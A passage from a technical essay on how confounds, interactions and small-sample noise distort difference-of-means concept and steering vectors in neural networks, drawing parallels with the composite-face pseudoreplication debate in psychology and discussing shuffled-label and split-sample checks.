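A vector can also have a high cosine with the concept and still respond strongly to the confound when used as a probe. In the right-angled example, the presence of the concept raises the score $h \cdot v$ by $a \cdot v = \lVert a\rVert^2 = 1$, and the presence of the confound raises it by $b \cdot v = \Delta\lVert b\rVert^2 = 6.3$. At an imbalance of 0.1, the vector's cosine with the concept is 0.96, but the confound still raises the score by 0.9, so a text with only the confound would score almost as high as a text with only the concept. The length of $b$ is squared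 because a longer $b$ both lengthens the confound's part of the vector and moves texts with the confound further in that direction.

Steering with $a + 0.7b$ adds the full effect of the concept to the activation, along with 70% of the full effect of the confound.

### Several confounds, and effects that don't add

Real groups of texts differ in many ways at once. If confound $k$ adds $b_k$ and has imbalance $\Delta_k$, the same subtraction gives

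$$v = a + \sum_k \Delta_k\, b_k$$

Small imbalances can therefore accumulate. One confound of length 3 with an imbalance of 0.1 leaves the cosine between the difference and the concept at 0.96. Ten such confounds, at right angles to the concept and to one another, lower it to 0.73, although none would look alarming on its own. Confounds that shift the difference in opposite directions can also cancel, but only by chance.

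The model assumes so far that the concept has the same effect whether or not the confound is present. It may not. A network might represent anger in dialogue differently from anger in narration, for example. An extra vector $c$, which appears only when both attributes are present, covers this case:

$$h_i = m + C_i\,a + D_i\,b + C_i D_i\,c + \varepsilon_i$$

The difference of means becomes $a + \Delta b + q_+ c$. Balancing the groups makes $\Delta$ zero but doesn't remove the interaction $c$, because its weight $q_+$ is the share of *target* examples with the confound. The vector is $a + 0.9c$ if 90% of both groups are dialogue, and $a + 0.1c$ if 10% are. Both vectors are correct averages of the concept's effect, each over its own mix of texts. When $c$ is large, "the vector for anger" is therefore ambiguous unless the mix is specified.

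### Recovering the effect of the concept

If the confound is known, the simplest remedy is stratification, which means comparing target and comparison examples separately with and without the confound. In the worked example, the target examples with the confound average (1, 3) and the comparison examples with it average (0, 3), so their difference is (1, 0). Without the confound, the averages are (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the difference is again (1, 0). Any weighted average of these two differences is $a$, whereas the plain difference of means was (1, 2.1).

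Matched pairs are the extreme case of stratification, since each pair is its own group. *Contrastive Activation Addition*, a common method for making steering vectors, averages the differences within many pairs, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) builds its vectors the same way. An older method, Activation Addition, subtracts one prompt's activations from another's. With a single pair, every attribute that only one of the prompts has gets an imbalance of 1 or −1, so the researcher depends entirely on the two prompts being alike in everything but the concept.

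The other remedy is regression. For each number in the activation, the researcher finds the values of $m$, $a$ and $b$ that best predict it from $C$ and $D$ together. The difference of means is the special case with only the concept in the regression. EleutherAI's *oracle leace*, a post on the blog of a non-profit research group, proves the identity behind this: the covariance between activations and a yes-or-no label equals the variance of the label times the difference of means. Applied to the additive model, it gives

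$$v = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h, C)}{\mathrm{Var}(C)} = a + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(D, C)}{\mathrm{Var}(C)}\, b$$

The last fraction is the imbalance again. Statisticians know the second term as omitted-variable bias, the error that arises when a regression leaves out something that both affects the outcome and goes together with a variable in the regression. Including $D$ removes it. The general solution, with $z = (C, D)$, is

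$$[\,a \;\; b\,] = \Sigma_{hz}\,\Sigma_{zz}^{-1}$$

where $\Sigma_{hz}$ holds the covariances between activations and labels, and $\Sigma_{zz}$ those among the labels. Haufe and colleagues derive the same expression for their hidden factors and note when the inverse matrix is unnecessary. If the factors are uncorrelated, the plain covariance with each one is enough. For concept vectors, that means zero imbalance.

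Both remedies need the same three conditions. The first is that all combinations of concept and confound occur. If every target example has the confound and no comparison example does, then $C$ and $D$ are identical columns, and infinitely many pairs of $a$ and $b$ fit the data equally well. AxBench has this problem with authorship, so no reanalysis of its examples could separate the concepts from authorship.

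The effects must also be additive, or the researcher must allow for the interaction. Stratification helps here because it produces one difference with the confound and one without it, and the researcher can check whether they agree before averaging them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared the activation difference within each training pair to the final steering vector, and found that steering worked better on datasets where the individual differences pointed the same way. High agreement doesn't rule out a confound, though, because a confound that separates every pair in the same direction will also make the differences agree more.

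Finally, the researcher must have measured the confound accurately. Suppose that in the worked example, a labelling model marks the confound correctly 90% of the time, with errors at random. Among the examples it marks as having the confound, 99% of the targets really have it, but only 69% of the comparisons do. Among those it marks as lacking the confound, 50% of the targets and 3% of the comparisons actually have it. Averaging the differences within the two groups leaves an imbalance of about 0.38, which is more than half the original 0.7 and still above the one third at which the confound dominates.

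### Patterns and filters

Haufe and colleagues explain how a filter, such as the weights of a trained classifier, differs from a pattern, such as the difference of means.

Their first example has two sensors. One records a brain signal plus a strong heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best filter is (1, −1). Someone who took large weights as a sign of brain activity would wrongly conclude that the signal reaches both sensors. The pattern is (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in the first sensor only.

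A second example shows how much the difference between the averages can differ from the weights of the best classifier. The two groups have averages of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so their averages differ only in the first measurement. Because the noise in the two measurements is correlated, the classifier that separates the groups best gives the second measurement twice as much weight as the first, even though the second contains no information about the groups on its own. These weights raise the correlation with the group label from 0.83, for the first measurement alone, to 0.92.

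Haufe and colleagues then simulated 100 datasets with 64 sensors, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and noise the rest. The covariance of each sensor with the label, which for two groups is proportional to the difference of means, recovered the true pattern with a correlation between 0.96 and 0.99. For the weights of trained classifiers, the correlation was between 0.44 and 0.76, depending on the form of regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The classifier weights also varied much more across datasets. Dividing each covariance by the sensor's spread, as is done when computing a correlation, lowered the match with the true pattern to 0.87, so standardising activations before averaging them may also distort the result.

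A filter $w$ can be converted into a pattern proportional to $\Sigma_x w$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the data. Neuroscientists use this conversion routinely. For example, *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it to four classifiers to find which brain connections distinguish the conditions. But the conversion can't remove a confound. Haufe and colleagues show that for a classifier fitted by least squares, it gives exactly the covariance between the data and the label, so the researcher ends up with the difference of means again, including any confounds it contained.

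### Noise and confounded labels

Researchers who study image networks usually call a concept vector a concept activation vector, and usually find it with a classifier. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, argued for using the pattern instead, and proved that for a yes-or-no concept the pattern reduces to the difference of means. To test it, they made pairs of images with and without an added concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion or extra brightness in an X-ray of a hand, and treated the change in the network's activations as the true direction.

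Pahde and colleagues found that the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the classifier weights were, at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three of their controlled datasets. The classifier weights were better at telling images with the concept from images without it. This is the trade-off that Haufe and colleagues describe, and Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend classifiers for detection.

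They also used the vectors to retrain networks to stop relying on the timestamp. In VGG16, the timestamp accounted for 62% of the relevance behind the original network's predictions, according to a method that traces predictions back to pixels. Retraining with classifier vectors reduced that share to between 54% and 60%, and retraining with the difference of means reduced it to 26%. In two other networks, the gap between the two kinds of vector was only one to three percentage points, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the network.

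This advantage does not extend to confounds. In their proof, Pahde and colleagues add noise to the activations and show that it drops out of the expected vector, because noise that is independent of the label has zero covariance with the label. A confound is by definition associated with the label, and its covariance with the label puts $\Delta b$ into the difference of means. They also count signals from other concepts as noise, which is fair as long as those concepts are equally common in both groups, and they leave the separation of correlated concepts to future work. The problem may have appeared in their X-ray experiment, where the difference of means corrected the network ResNet18 less well than some of the classifiers did. They suggest that other relevant signals may have correlated with the brightness direction.

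A classifier can sometimes handle confounds better than a difference of means. Suppose the task in the two-sensor example also makes people's hearts beat harder. The heartbeat then differs between the groups and enters the difference of means, but the filter (1, −1) still removes it completely. This works because the heartbeat varies within each group and the signal is otherwise free of noise.

Linear discriminant analysis, the classifier in Haufe and colleagues' second example, protects less against the confound as noise increases. It computes its weights by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance within the groups. In the earlier example with a 0.7 imbalance, now with equal noise added in every direction, the weights have a cosine of 0.98 with the concept when the noise's standard deviation is one third of the concept's length. The cosine falls to 0.71 when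 the standard deviation equals that length, and to 0.47 when it is three times that length, hardly better than the 0.43 of the difference of means. When noise makes the concept hard to read, the confound helps to predict the label, so a classifier trained to predict the label uses it. At an imbalance of 1, the confound doesn't vary within either group, and the two methods give the same direction.

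The researcher can't tell from accuracy which case applies. In the worked example, 90% of targets have the confound and 80% of comparisons don't, so a probe that detected only the confound would classify 85% of new examples correctly if the two groups were the same size.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, made probes of roughly this kind for 148 objects in photographs. For example, they trained a classifier to detect horses and collected 50 images without horses that it mislabelled as horses. They then trained a second classifier with those 50 images in place of the images of horses. Averaged over all the objects, the first kind of classifier was 81% accurate, and the second, which was trained without any images of its object, was 74% accurate. The two classifiers' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors of sinks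 and toilets.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from attributes that merely accompany the object. The experiment probably overstates how much. They chose the 50 images because the first classifier gave them high scores, which means the images' activations already point partly in the direction of its vector. A second classifier trained on those images would therefore point partly the same way, even if the first had learned only horses. The experiment does show, however, that a vector trained without images of horses can pass an accuracy test for horses.

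Neither method can correct labels that follow the wrong attribute. Suppose one researcher labels texts by whether they are angry, another labels the same texts by whether they contain insults, and the angry texts are exactly the ones that contain insults. Both researchers have the same activations and the same labels, so any method that uses only those will give both the same vector. Haufe and colleagues make the corresponding point about the brain, that data analysis can't distinguish processes that naturally occur together from processes that the experimenter's stimuli happened to trigger together.

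### The worst-case argument for the difference of means

In EleutherAI's *diff in means* (2023), Belrose offered a different kind of justification for the difference of means. The argument is attractive because it allows for imperfect labels. A researcher who wants to edit a model's concept of truth may have labels that reflect human misconceptions, or the model may use a concept that is only correlated with truth. The argument addresses which direction the researcher should add to the activations when the model's own concept is unknown.

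The argument's two main premises are that the model's concept has a linear readout, $\eta(h) = \beta \cdot h + \alpha$, with unknown weights $\beta$, and that this readout predicts the researcher's labels at least slightly better than a constant guess. The loss function used to measure prediction must be convex, and it must decrease when the readout is higher on positive examples or lower on negative ones. Most common classification losses meet these conditions.

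These premises imply that $\beta \cdot v > 0$, where $v$ is the difference of means. If $\beta \cdot v$ were zero or negative, the readout would be no higher on average for positive examples than for negative ones. Because the loss is convex, replacing each prediction with its group's average can't increase the expected loss. Because those averages are equal or in the wrong order, replacing both with the overall average can't increase it either. The overall average is a constant guess, so the readout would do no better than a constant guess, which contradicts the second premise.

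Adding $v$ to an activation therefore raises *every* readout that satisfies the premises. No other direction has this property, and in this sense the difference of means is worst-case optimal. The premises don't constrain the part of $\beta$ at right angles to $v$, so if the added vector has any component at right angles to $v$, some permitted readout has a large enough negative weight along that component to fall instead of rise.

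The guarantee covers the direction of the change but not its size. A readout with a tiny slope can beat a constant guess by a tiny margin, and adding $v$ would barely change its output. The argument also applies to the true averages of the two groups, which a small sample only estimates.

The guarantee covers every readout that satisfies its premises, which can include readouts of a confound. In the worked example, a readout of the confound alone predicts the labels with 85% accuracy, so it satisfies the premises, as does a readout of the concept. For readouts with weights of length 1, adding $v$ raises the confound's readout by 2.1 and the concept's by 1. A researcher who relies on the guarantee to move the model's concept, whatever it is, therefore also moves everything else that predicts the labels. If the confound opposes the concept strongly enough to make $v \cdot a$ negative, a readout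 along $a$ fails the second premise, and the guarantee no longer covers it.

Results on removing concepts depend on the labels in the same way. EleutherAI's *oracle leace* shows that when half the examples have the concept, the smallest edit that makes a label linearly undetectable is to subtract $\tfrac{1}{2}v$ from each positive example and add $\tfrac{1}{2}v$ to each negative one. *MidSteer* proves a formal equivalence between standard steering and LEACE, the erasure method from which that edit derives. In the worked example, the edit would remove the concept's effect and 0.7 of the confound's effect from the difference between the groups, because both help make the label detectable.

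## Chance differences between small groups

The formula $v = a + \Delta b$ describes averages over unlimited examples. Two small groups differ by chance in nearly every attribute, even when they come from the same population, and the difference of means includes those differences. Researchers who work with composite faces have often overlooked this problem, perhaps because they test the composites on so many people that the results seem reliable.

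### Birthdays and height

DeBruine (2020), in *Composite Images*, illustrates the problem with a deliberately absurd hypothesis, that women born on odd days are taller than women born on even days. DeBruine simulated the heights of 20 women from a single distribution and assigned ten to each group. In the reported run, the odd-day women averaged 161.2 cm and the even-day women 156.7 cm by chance. A t-test on the 20 heights correctly found no significant difference (p = 0.09).

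The simulation then replaces each group with one woman of that group's average height, the equivalent of a composite face, and 100 raters judge which of the two women is taller. Their estimates are poor, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, but 65 of them choose the odd-day woman, which is significantly better than guessing (p = 0.004).

Raters can see the 4.5 cm difference between the two particular figures, and a new set of raters would see it too, but this doesn't show that odd-day women in general are taller. The t-test checks that by taking into account how much women's heights vary.

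The result of one run could be due to chance, so a later version of the simulation repeats the procedure 10,000 times, with 50 raters and a standard deviation of 7 cm for the women's heights. Comparing the women directly gives a false positive in 4.97% of runs, as expected with a 5% threshold. Comparing the raters' estimates gives a false positive in 18.4% of runs if the hypothesis predicts a direction, and in 28.1% if a difference in either direction counts.

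A short calculation reproduces these figures. The gap between two averages of ten women has a variance of $2 \times 7^2/10 = 9.8$. The raters' errors add $2 \times 10^2/50 = 4$. A significance test on the ratings accounts only for the raters' errors, which give the gap a standard deviation of 2 cm, so any measured gap above about 4 cm counts as significant. But the measured gaps have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{9.8 + 4} = 3.7$ cm, and about 28% of them exceed 4 cm.

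Adding raters makes this worse, because it shrinks the 4 and leaves the 9.8 unchanged. The test becomes more sensitive to a gap that was there by chance from the start. The same calculation gives these false positive rates for larger numbers of raters:

| Raters | Predicted direction only | Either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18% | 28% |
| 500 | 37% | 70% |
| 5,000 | 46% | 90% |

As the number of raters grows, the rates approach 50% and 100%, because every pair of composites differs at least slightly and half of the differences go in the predicted direction.

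The typical size of the chance gap depends only on the number of faces. If an attribute has a standard deviation of 1, an average over $n$ faces has a variance of $1/n$, so the gap between two composites of ten faces has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{1}{10}} \approx 0.45$$

The median gap is then 0.30. The mean is 0.36, which matches DeBruine's simulation. Reducing the median to 0.1 would require about 90 faces in each composite.

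These figures are for a single attribute, but faces have many. Among 20 unrelated attributes, the largest chance gap between two composites of ten faces is typically about 0.95 standard deviations. Someone comparing the two composites will naturally pick out the largest gap.

### The Faceaurus composites

The critique concerned a widely used set of composites called the Personality Faceaurus, which the psychologist Nicholas Holtzman made for a study published in 2011. Holtzman photographed 33 men and 48 women and measured their personalities from self-ratings and ratings by people who knew them. For each trait and sex, he averaged the ten highest-scoring faces into one composite and the ten lowest-scoring faces into another. He then showed 105 raters pairs of composites for the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. For all three traits and both sexes, the raters picked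 the higher-scoring composite more often than chance.

*All the Dark Triad and some of the Big Five traits* (Alper, Bayrak and Yilmaz, 2021) repeated the test with 880 participants in the United States and Turkey. Two of its three studies were preregistered, which prevents researchers from choosing the analysis after seeing the results. Participants from both countries again identified all the dark triad traits, but they all judged the same composites that Holtzman had made. DeBruine argued that the original test had an effective sample size of two, and that repeating it with the same pictures adds no evidence that the traits are visible in faces.

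Counting the two averages as only two data points understates the evidence, because an average of ten faces is a better guide to a group than one face is. But a rater who sees only the averages can't tell how much the faces within each group vary, and so can't judge whether the gap between the groups is larger than chance would produce.

The six successes in Holtzman's study are also weaker evidence than they look, because they were not independent. People who score low on one dark triad trait tend to score low on the others, and five of the ten men in each low composite appeared in all three. If the composites for the three traits had been identical within each sex, the six successes would have amounted to two coin tosses, which both come up heads one time in four. Six independent tosses all come up heads one time in 64, and the probability of Holtzman's result by chance lies somewhere between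 these two figures.

The Faceaurus contains 188 composites made from the faces of 81 people, covering 47 traits. The male composites for high agreeableness and low psychopathy share seven of their ten faces, so nobody can tell which of the two traits a rater has detected. By August 2021, researchers had used the set in 21 peer-reviewed papers, with an average of 602 raters. Fourteen reported how many faces went into each composite. Only Holtzman's paper reported how many people he had photographed, and none of the 21 listed the small sample of faces as a limitation.

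This is pseudoreplication, or treating repeated measurements of the same thing as independent cases. If 200 people each measure the same man and the same woman, the averages estimate those two people's heights very accurately but provide little evidence about whether men are taller than women.

Some studies still have this problem even though they show raters many different faces, because the researchers use the difference between one pair of composites to make a high and a low version of each face. Every high and low pair therefore contains the same difference from the same 20 people, much as if the researchers had shown one pair of composites against different backgrounds.

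Alper partly accepted the criticism. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, he listed DeBruine's post as further reading and wrote that participants may have been "just lucky with these particular composites of faces". Holtzman linked to the post from his page about the Faceaurus.

New composites are a better test, and the results have been mixed. Masui, Yoshizumi and Nakajima (2024), in *Men with high dark triad personality traits can accurately infer dark triad traits*, photographed 31 men and 28 women in Japan, made composites of five faces each, and showed them to 170 participants. Participants tended to choose the right composite in the three female pairs and the wrong one in the three male pairs, and all six comparisons were significant. The paper also summarises an earlier replication with new composites, which found accurate judgements of narcissism in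 both sexes but of psychopathy only in men.

Masui and colleagues conclude that the traits are visible in women but hard to identify in men. Chance differences explain the results at least as well. Even if the traits were invisible, composites of the male participants would still have differed, and raters would have agreed about which looked nastier. This can explain scores reliably below chance, which difficulty alone cannot. With five faces per composite, the median gap due to chance is 0.43 standard deviations. The paper mentions the small number of faces as a possible reason for the result in men, but it applies equally to the women.

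### Sampling error in a concept vector

An activation has thousands of dimensions, and the averages of two small groups differ by chance in all of them. Let $\hat v$ be the difference of means that a researcher computes, and $v$ the one that unlimited examples of the same kind would give. In a dimension with variance $\sigma_k^2$, the target average has an error with variance $\sigma_k^2/n_+$ and the comparison average has one with variance $\sigma_k^2/n_-$. The groups are independent, so the two variances add. Summing over all dimensions gives the expected squared length of the error:

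$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat v - v \rVert^2 = \Big(\sum_k \sigma_k^2\Big)\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right)$$

If the two groups have different variances, each total is divided by its own number of examples.

Suppose a layer has 4,096 uncorrelated dimensions, each with a variance of 1, and a concept shifts activations by a vector of length 10. The concept would be easy to detect if its direction were known, because the groups would be ten standard deviations apart along it. With ten examples in each group, the difference between the group averages has an expected squared error of $4096 \times 0.2 = 819$, so the error has a length of about 28.6. This error is nearly perpendicular to the true shift, because only one of the 4,096 dimensions lies along that shift. The cosine between the computed difference and the true shift is therefore about $10/\sqrt{100 + 819} = 0.33$.

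| Examples per side | Length of the error | Cosine with the true shift | Cosine between two independent vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.6 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 12.8 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 6.4 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

High accuracy and wide separation can be misleading. A vector computed from ten examples per group separates new examples by about 3.3 standard deviations, so it classifies about 95% of them correctly, even though most of its length is noise. The separation is far larger on the examples used to compute the vector, but that is not evidence of a concept. Two random groups of ten with no conceptual difference between them would give a vector about 28.6 long, and their projections onto it would lie nearly 29 standard deviations apart.

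The noise may harm steering less than its length would imply. Adding the raw vector moves an activation by the full 10 along the concept and by 28.6 in irrelevant directions, but the activations of two ordinary texts in this example already differ by about 90. How much the irrelevant movement affects the output depends on the model.

More comparison examples help only up to a point, because the $1/n_+$ term remains. With 50 target examples, even an unlimited comparison set raises the cosine only from 0.62 to 0.74. Wenkmann and Garreau's $1/N$ result applies only to the comparison-set term, because they keep the concept examples fixed.

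### Correlated dimensions and paired prompts

In real activations the dimensions are correlated. The expected squared error stays the same, because it depends only on the total variance, but the error is concentrated in the directions where activations vary most. A common measure of how many directions matter is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_k \lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the variances along the principal axes. If all the variance in the example lay in 20 equal directions, $d_{\text{eff}}$ would be 20 instead of 4,096.

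It then matters much more whether the concept lies along one of those 20 directions. If it lies outside them, chance differences don't change the component along the concept, and the researcher could remove most of the noise by giving the 20 directions less weight. If it lies along one of them, the error in that component has a standard deviation of 6.4 with ten examples on each side. Since the true shift is 10, the computed vector would point away from the concept about 6% of the time.

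Correlation also makes two vectors more likely to agree by chance. If both consist only of chance differences, their cosine has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$, which is 0.016 when variance is spread equally over 4,096 directions and 0.22 when it is spread equally over 20. A cosine of 0.3 can therefore be strong evidence of a common cause in one network and weak evidence in another.

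Paired prompts reduce the error. If the two members of a pair have a correlation of $r$ in every dimension, the expected squared error for $n$ pairs is $2(1-r)/n$ times the total variance. In the example, ten pairs with $r = 0.9$ give a cosine of 0.74, which would take 100 unpaired prompts on each side. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. If 200 pairs come from four sentence templates, template-specific effects average over only four cases, however many words the researcher substitutes into each template.

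### Measurements of stability

Researchers don't know the true shift, so they can't measure a vector's cosine with it, but they can compare two vectors computed from separate samples. In the example above, the cosine between these vectors is about the square of each one's cosine with the true shift, because both contain that shift and their errors are unrelated. A cosine of 0.81 between them therefore suggests that each has a cosine of about 0.9 with the vector that unlimited data of the same kind would give.

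*CircuitSteer* (2026) reports one such comparison on the model Gemma-2-2B. The researchers drew contrastive examples twice from fixed pools and built steering vectors from each draw. Averaged over layers, the cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Both versions also gave similar results when used for steering.

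This is reassuring, but it probably overstates the stability of an ordinary difference of means. Two draws from the same pool can share examples, along with any errors those examples introduce. The same is true of the overlapping subsets behind the very stable chain-of-thought vectors. *CircuitSteer* averages directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a fixed dictionary of features, rather than averaging activations directly. It attributes the stability to this average hardly depending on which connections between features the method selects. The selected connections overlapped by only 58% to 77%.

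*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors for the same cue built from different sets of questions. In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors from two question sets and from pooled data had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with one another, but a vector from another question set aligned with none of them. That mismatch may be due to the choice of layer rather than chance, because the researchers had selected that vector at layer 3, much earlier than the others. The question sets also differ in content, so these cosines reflect both sampling error and systematic differences.

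Changing how the prompts are written can have a similar effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares seven types of prompt for the same behaviours and finds that the resulting vectors point in different directions but steer about equally well. Resampling within one type of prompt would not reveal this variation.

### One vector, many test prompts

Researchers commonly compute one steering vector, add it to the activations for hundreds of test prompts, and calculate a confidence interval from the variation among the prompts. This is the same design as one pair of composites and hundreds of raters. Suppose that the effect of vector $k$ on prompt $j$ is

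$$y_{jk} = \beta + u_k + e_{jk}$$

where $\beta$ is the average effect of vectors made this way, $u_k$ is the part peculiar to this vector because of the examples behind it, and $e_{jk}$ is variation between prompts. With one vector and $m$ prompts, the variance of the measured effect around $\beta$ is $\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2/m$. An interval based only on the prompts includes the second term and leaves out the first. More prompts make it narrower around $\beta + u_k$, which need not be close to $\beta$.

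An engineer who wants to know whether a particular vector makes a particular model more polite needs to estimate $\beta + u_k$, and can do so by testing the vector on many prompts. This test doesn't justify a conclusion about politeness itself, because a vector can reliably change the output due to a chance difference in the 20 examples that produced it.

*GEMS* (2026) tested random vectors, which represent no concept, generated with three random seeds. Each test measured how often a vector raised the probability of a group of words across 50 items. Four of the 18 tests were significant at the 5% level, when about one would be expected by chance. The vectors raised the probability in 10% to 76% of cases, and the direction of the effect wasn't consistent between seeds. Any fixed vector shifts the output in some direction, so with enough items nearly every random vector would have a significant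 effect. The vectors built for a purpose raised the probability in 77% of cases on average and in a consistent direction, which is better evidence than significance.

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a popular method for image networks, has the same weakness. It measures how often moving an image's activation along a concept vector raises the score for a class, for example whether stripes make "zebra" more likely. The researcher repeats the calculation with several random comparison sets and runs a t-test on the scores to check that the effect isn't due to chance. But the concept images stay the same in each repetition, so a chance pattern in them affects all the scores alike, and more repetitions make its effect more statistically significant.

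Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging over repetitions for another purpose, to make the TCAV score more reproducible for a given set of concept images. The score counts images on either side of zero, and images close to zero keep switching sides however precise the vector is. In most of their experiments, the variance of the score therefore stayed roughly constant as they enlarged the comparison set, while averaging over $s$ independent repetitions reduced it in proportion to $1/s$.

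### Checks for chance differences

For faces, the most direct remedy is to show raters the individual photographs and analyse the ratings with a mixed-effects model, which estimates both variation between faces and variation between raters. Not every rater has to see every face. In one simulated study, 200 raters each judged 20 of 200 faces, half from each trait group. The model estimated a group difference of 0.52 with a standard error of 0.17. About two thirds of the squared standard error came from differences between faces, so unlimited raters would have reduced the standard error only to 0.14, and reducing it further would have required more faces.

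Researchers who are not allowed to show identifiable faces can randomly split the same photographs into two groups many times and make a pair of composites from each split. Raters also judge these pairs, and the p-value is the share of random pairs whose result is at least as extreme as the real pair's.

The equivalent for networks is to shuffle the labels, so that each example lands in the target or comparison group at random, and compute the difference of means again. With $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

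$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{T_{\text{shuffled}} \ge T_{\text{real}}\}}{1 + B}$$

where $T$ is any statistic of interest, such as the length of the vector or its effect on the output. In the example with ten examples a side, the squared length is about 919 with the real labels and about 824 with shuffled ones, give or take 18. The test would detect the difference between the groups easily. It would not make the vector accurate, since its cosine with the true shift is still 0.33, and a systematic imbalance would pass the test just as well as a concept.

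The labels have to be shuffled before the activations are averaged. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) studies a direction that orders 75 social roles from micro to macro, in five levels of 15, and compares shuffling before and after averaging, with 20,000 shuffles per test. One test keeps the original direction and shuffles the labels of the roles projected onto it. This gives strong evidence for the ordering, but only if one takes the direction as given. The other tests rebuild the direction after every shuffle and give weaker evidence. The difference between the top two levels was not significant.

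As a control, steering experiments more commonly use a random vector of the same length as the one being tested. *SteerCheck* (2026) criticises this as a narrow comparison, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost all nearly perpendicular to the tested vector. They are also drawn without regard to the directions in which activations vary. A vector computed from shuffled labels reflects that variation, so it is a more demanding control.

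Shuffled vectors have the opposite problem, that they can retain some of the concept. In *SteerCheck*'s tests of a vector against sycophancy, 25.3% of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. A calculation for paired prompts shows how this can happen. Let the differences within pairs have mean $v$ and total variance $T$, and let each shuffle reverse a random selection of them. The reversals rarely balance exactly, so part of $v$ survives, and for a reasonably large number of pairs the cosine with the real vector is about

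$$\frac{z\,\lVert v\rVert}{\sqrt{z^2\lVert v\rVert^2 + T}}$$

where $z$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The number of pairs cancels out, because the surviving part of $v$ and the noise shrink at the same rate, and rescaling the shuffled vector to the length of the real one restores both. If $\lVert v\rVert^2$ equals $T$, about 28% of shuffled vectors have a cosine above 0.5.

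A shuffled-label test remains valid when some of the shuffled vectors resemble the concept vector, provided the labels are interchangeable if there is no effect. But the test is less able to detect a real effect, because those shuffled vectors steer the model in the same direction. Failure to beat them is therefore weak evidence against the concept vector, and researchers should report the cosines between the shuffled vectors and the concept vector along with the result.

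The most informative check is to build several vectors from separate sets of prompts. A researcher with 1,000 pairs can make ten vectors from 100 pairs each, steer with all ten, and calculate the uncertainty from the variation between them. Each one is noisier than a vector built from all 1,000 pairs, so the researcher can still use the combined vector in practice. The researcher can also run a mixed-effects analysis on the ten vectors, with vectors in place of faces and test prompts in place of raters.

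When there are too few examples for that, the analysis can at least account for the groups in the data. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) applies one fixed vector to the prompt pairs in each combination of setting and behaviour. For its main confidence intervals, it resamples whole combinations instead of individual pairs, because pairs that share a vector aren't independent. The effective sample size is then the number of combinations, which is much smaller than the number of prompts but closer to the number of times the researchers have tested the method.

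## Attributes that accompany the concept in the examples

Larger samples reduce chance differences between groups, but some attributes accompany a concept in almost any collection of examples. Most photographs of horses show grass, and most false statements about geography combine words that rarely occur together. Researchers have measured how much such attributes contribute to a vector, first for objects in photographs and more recently for truth and deception.

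### Objects and their surroundings

The classifiers that learned to detect horses without seeing any came from an experiment on ResNet50, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier for each object on 50 images with the object and 50 without it, then tested it on 100 more of each. The ordinary classifiers averaged 81% accuracy. Those trained on false positives, the images that the ordinary classifiers had mislabelled as containing the object, were 74% accurate. Guessing would be 50% accurate, so they kept about three quarters of the advantage over guessing. The false positives also show what the ordinary classifiers responded to, which for cars included roads and buildings. For buildings, many vectors responded to the upper corners of the picture, which the researchers suspect is a way of detecting sky.

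The vectors for different objects also reflect the scenes they appear in. The vectors for sky and toilet have a cosine of −0.37, even though the two concepts are not opposites. Photographs of toilets are taken indoors, and the toilet vector probably includes the indoor setting. Its cosine with the vector for countertop, another indoor object, is 0.54.

The researchers made false-positive versions only of trained classifiers, but they ran their other tests on the difference of means too. With 50 images on each side, it was 80% accurate, compared with 83% for the classifier. When they replaced the background of every test image with a random one, accuracy fell to 54% for the difference of means and 55% for the classifier. They then traced each positive score back to regions of the image. With the difference of means, only 14% of the evidence for the object came from the object itself, and with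 the classifier, only 16% did.

These tests may exaggerate the problem, because a horse pasted into a random scene is an unusual picture and some of the objects fill only 1% of the image. Even vectors trained to match the objects' outlines, which should have relied least on the background, were only 59% accurate on the altered images. The vectors also contain some information about the object itself. Moving activations along the dog vector raised the network's scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, but raised its scores for most other classes only about half the time.

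More training images improved the accuracy of the classifiers but not of the difference of means. This fits the formula $v = a + \Delta b$, which doesn't depend on the number of examples. If 100 horses stand in fields and a researcher replaces one with a horse on a beach, the imbalance falls by only 0.01, but a classifier can change its weights to classify that image correctly. With only ten training examples, the two methods gave almost the same vector.

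### Contrast pairs for truth

Researchers who study truth can write their own examples, so they can hold many more attributes constant than someone collecting photographs can. A contrast pair consists of the same question with opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts differ only in the answer word and in whether the answer is true.

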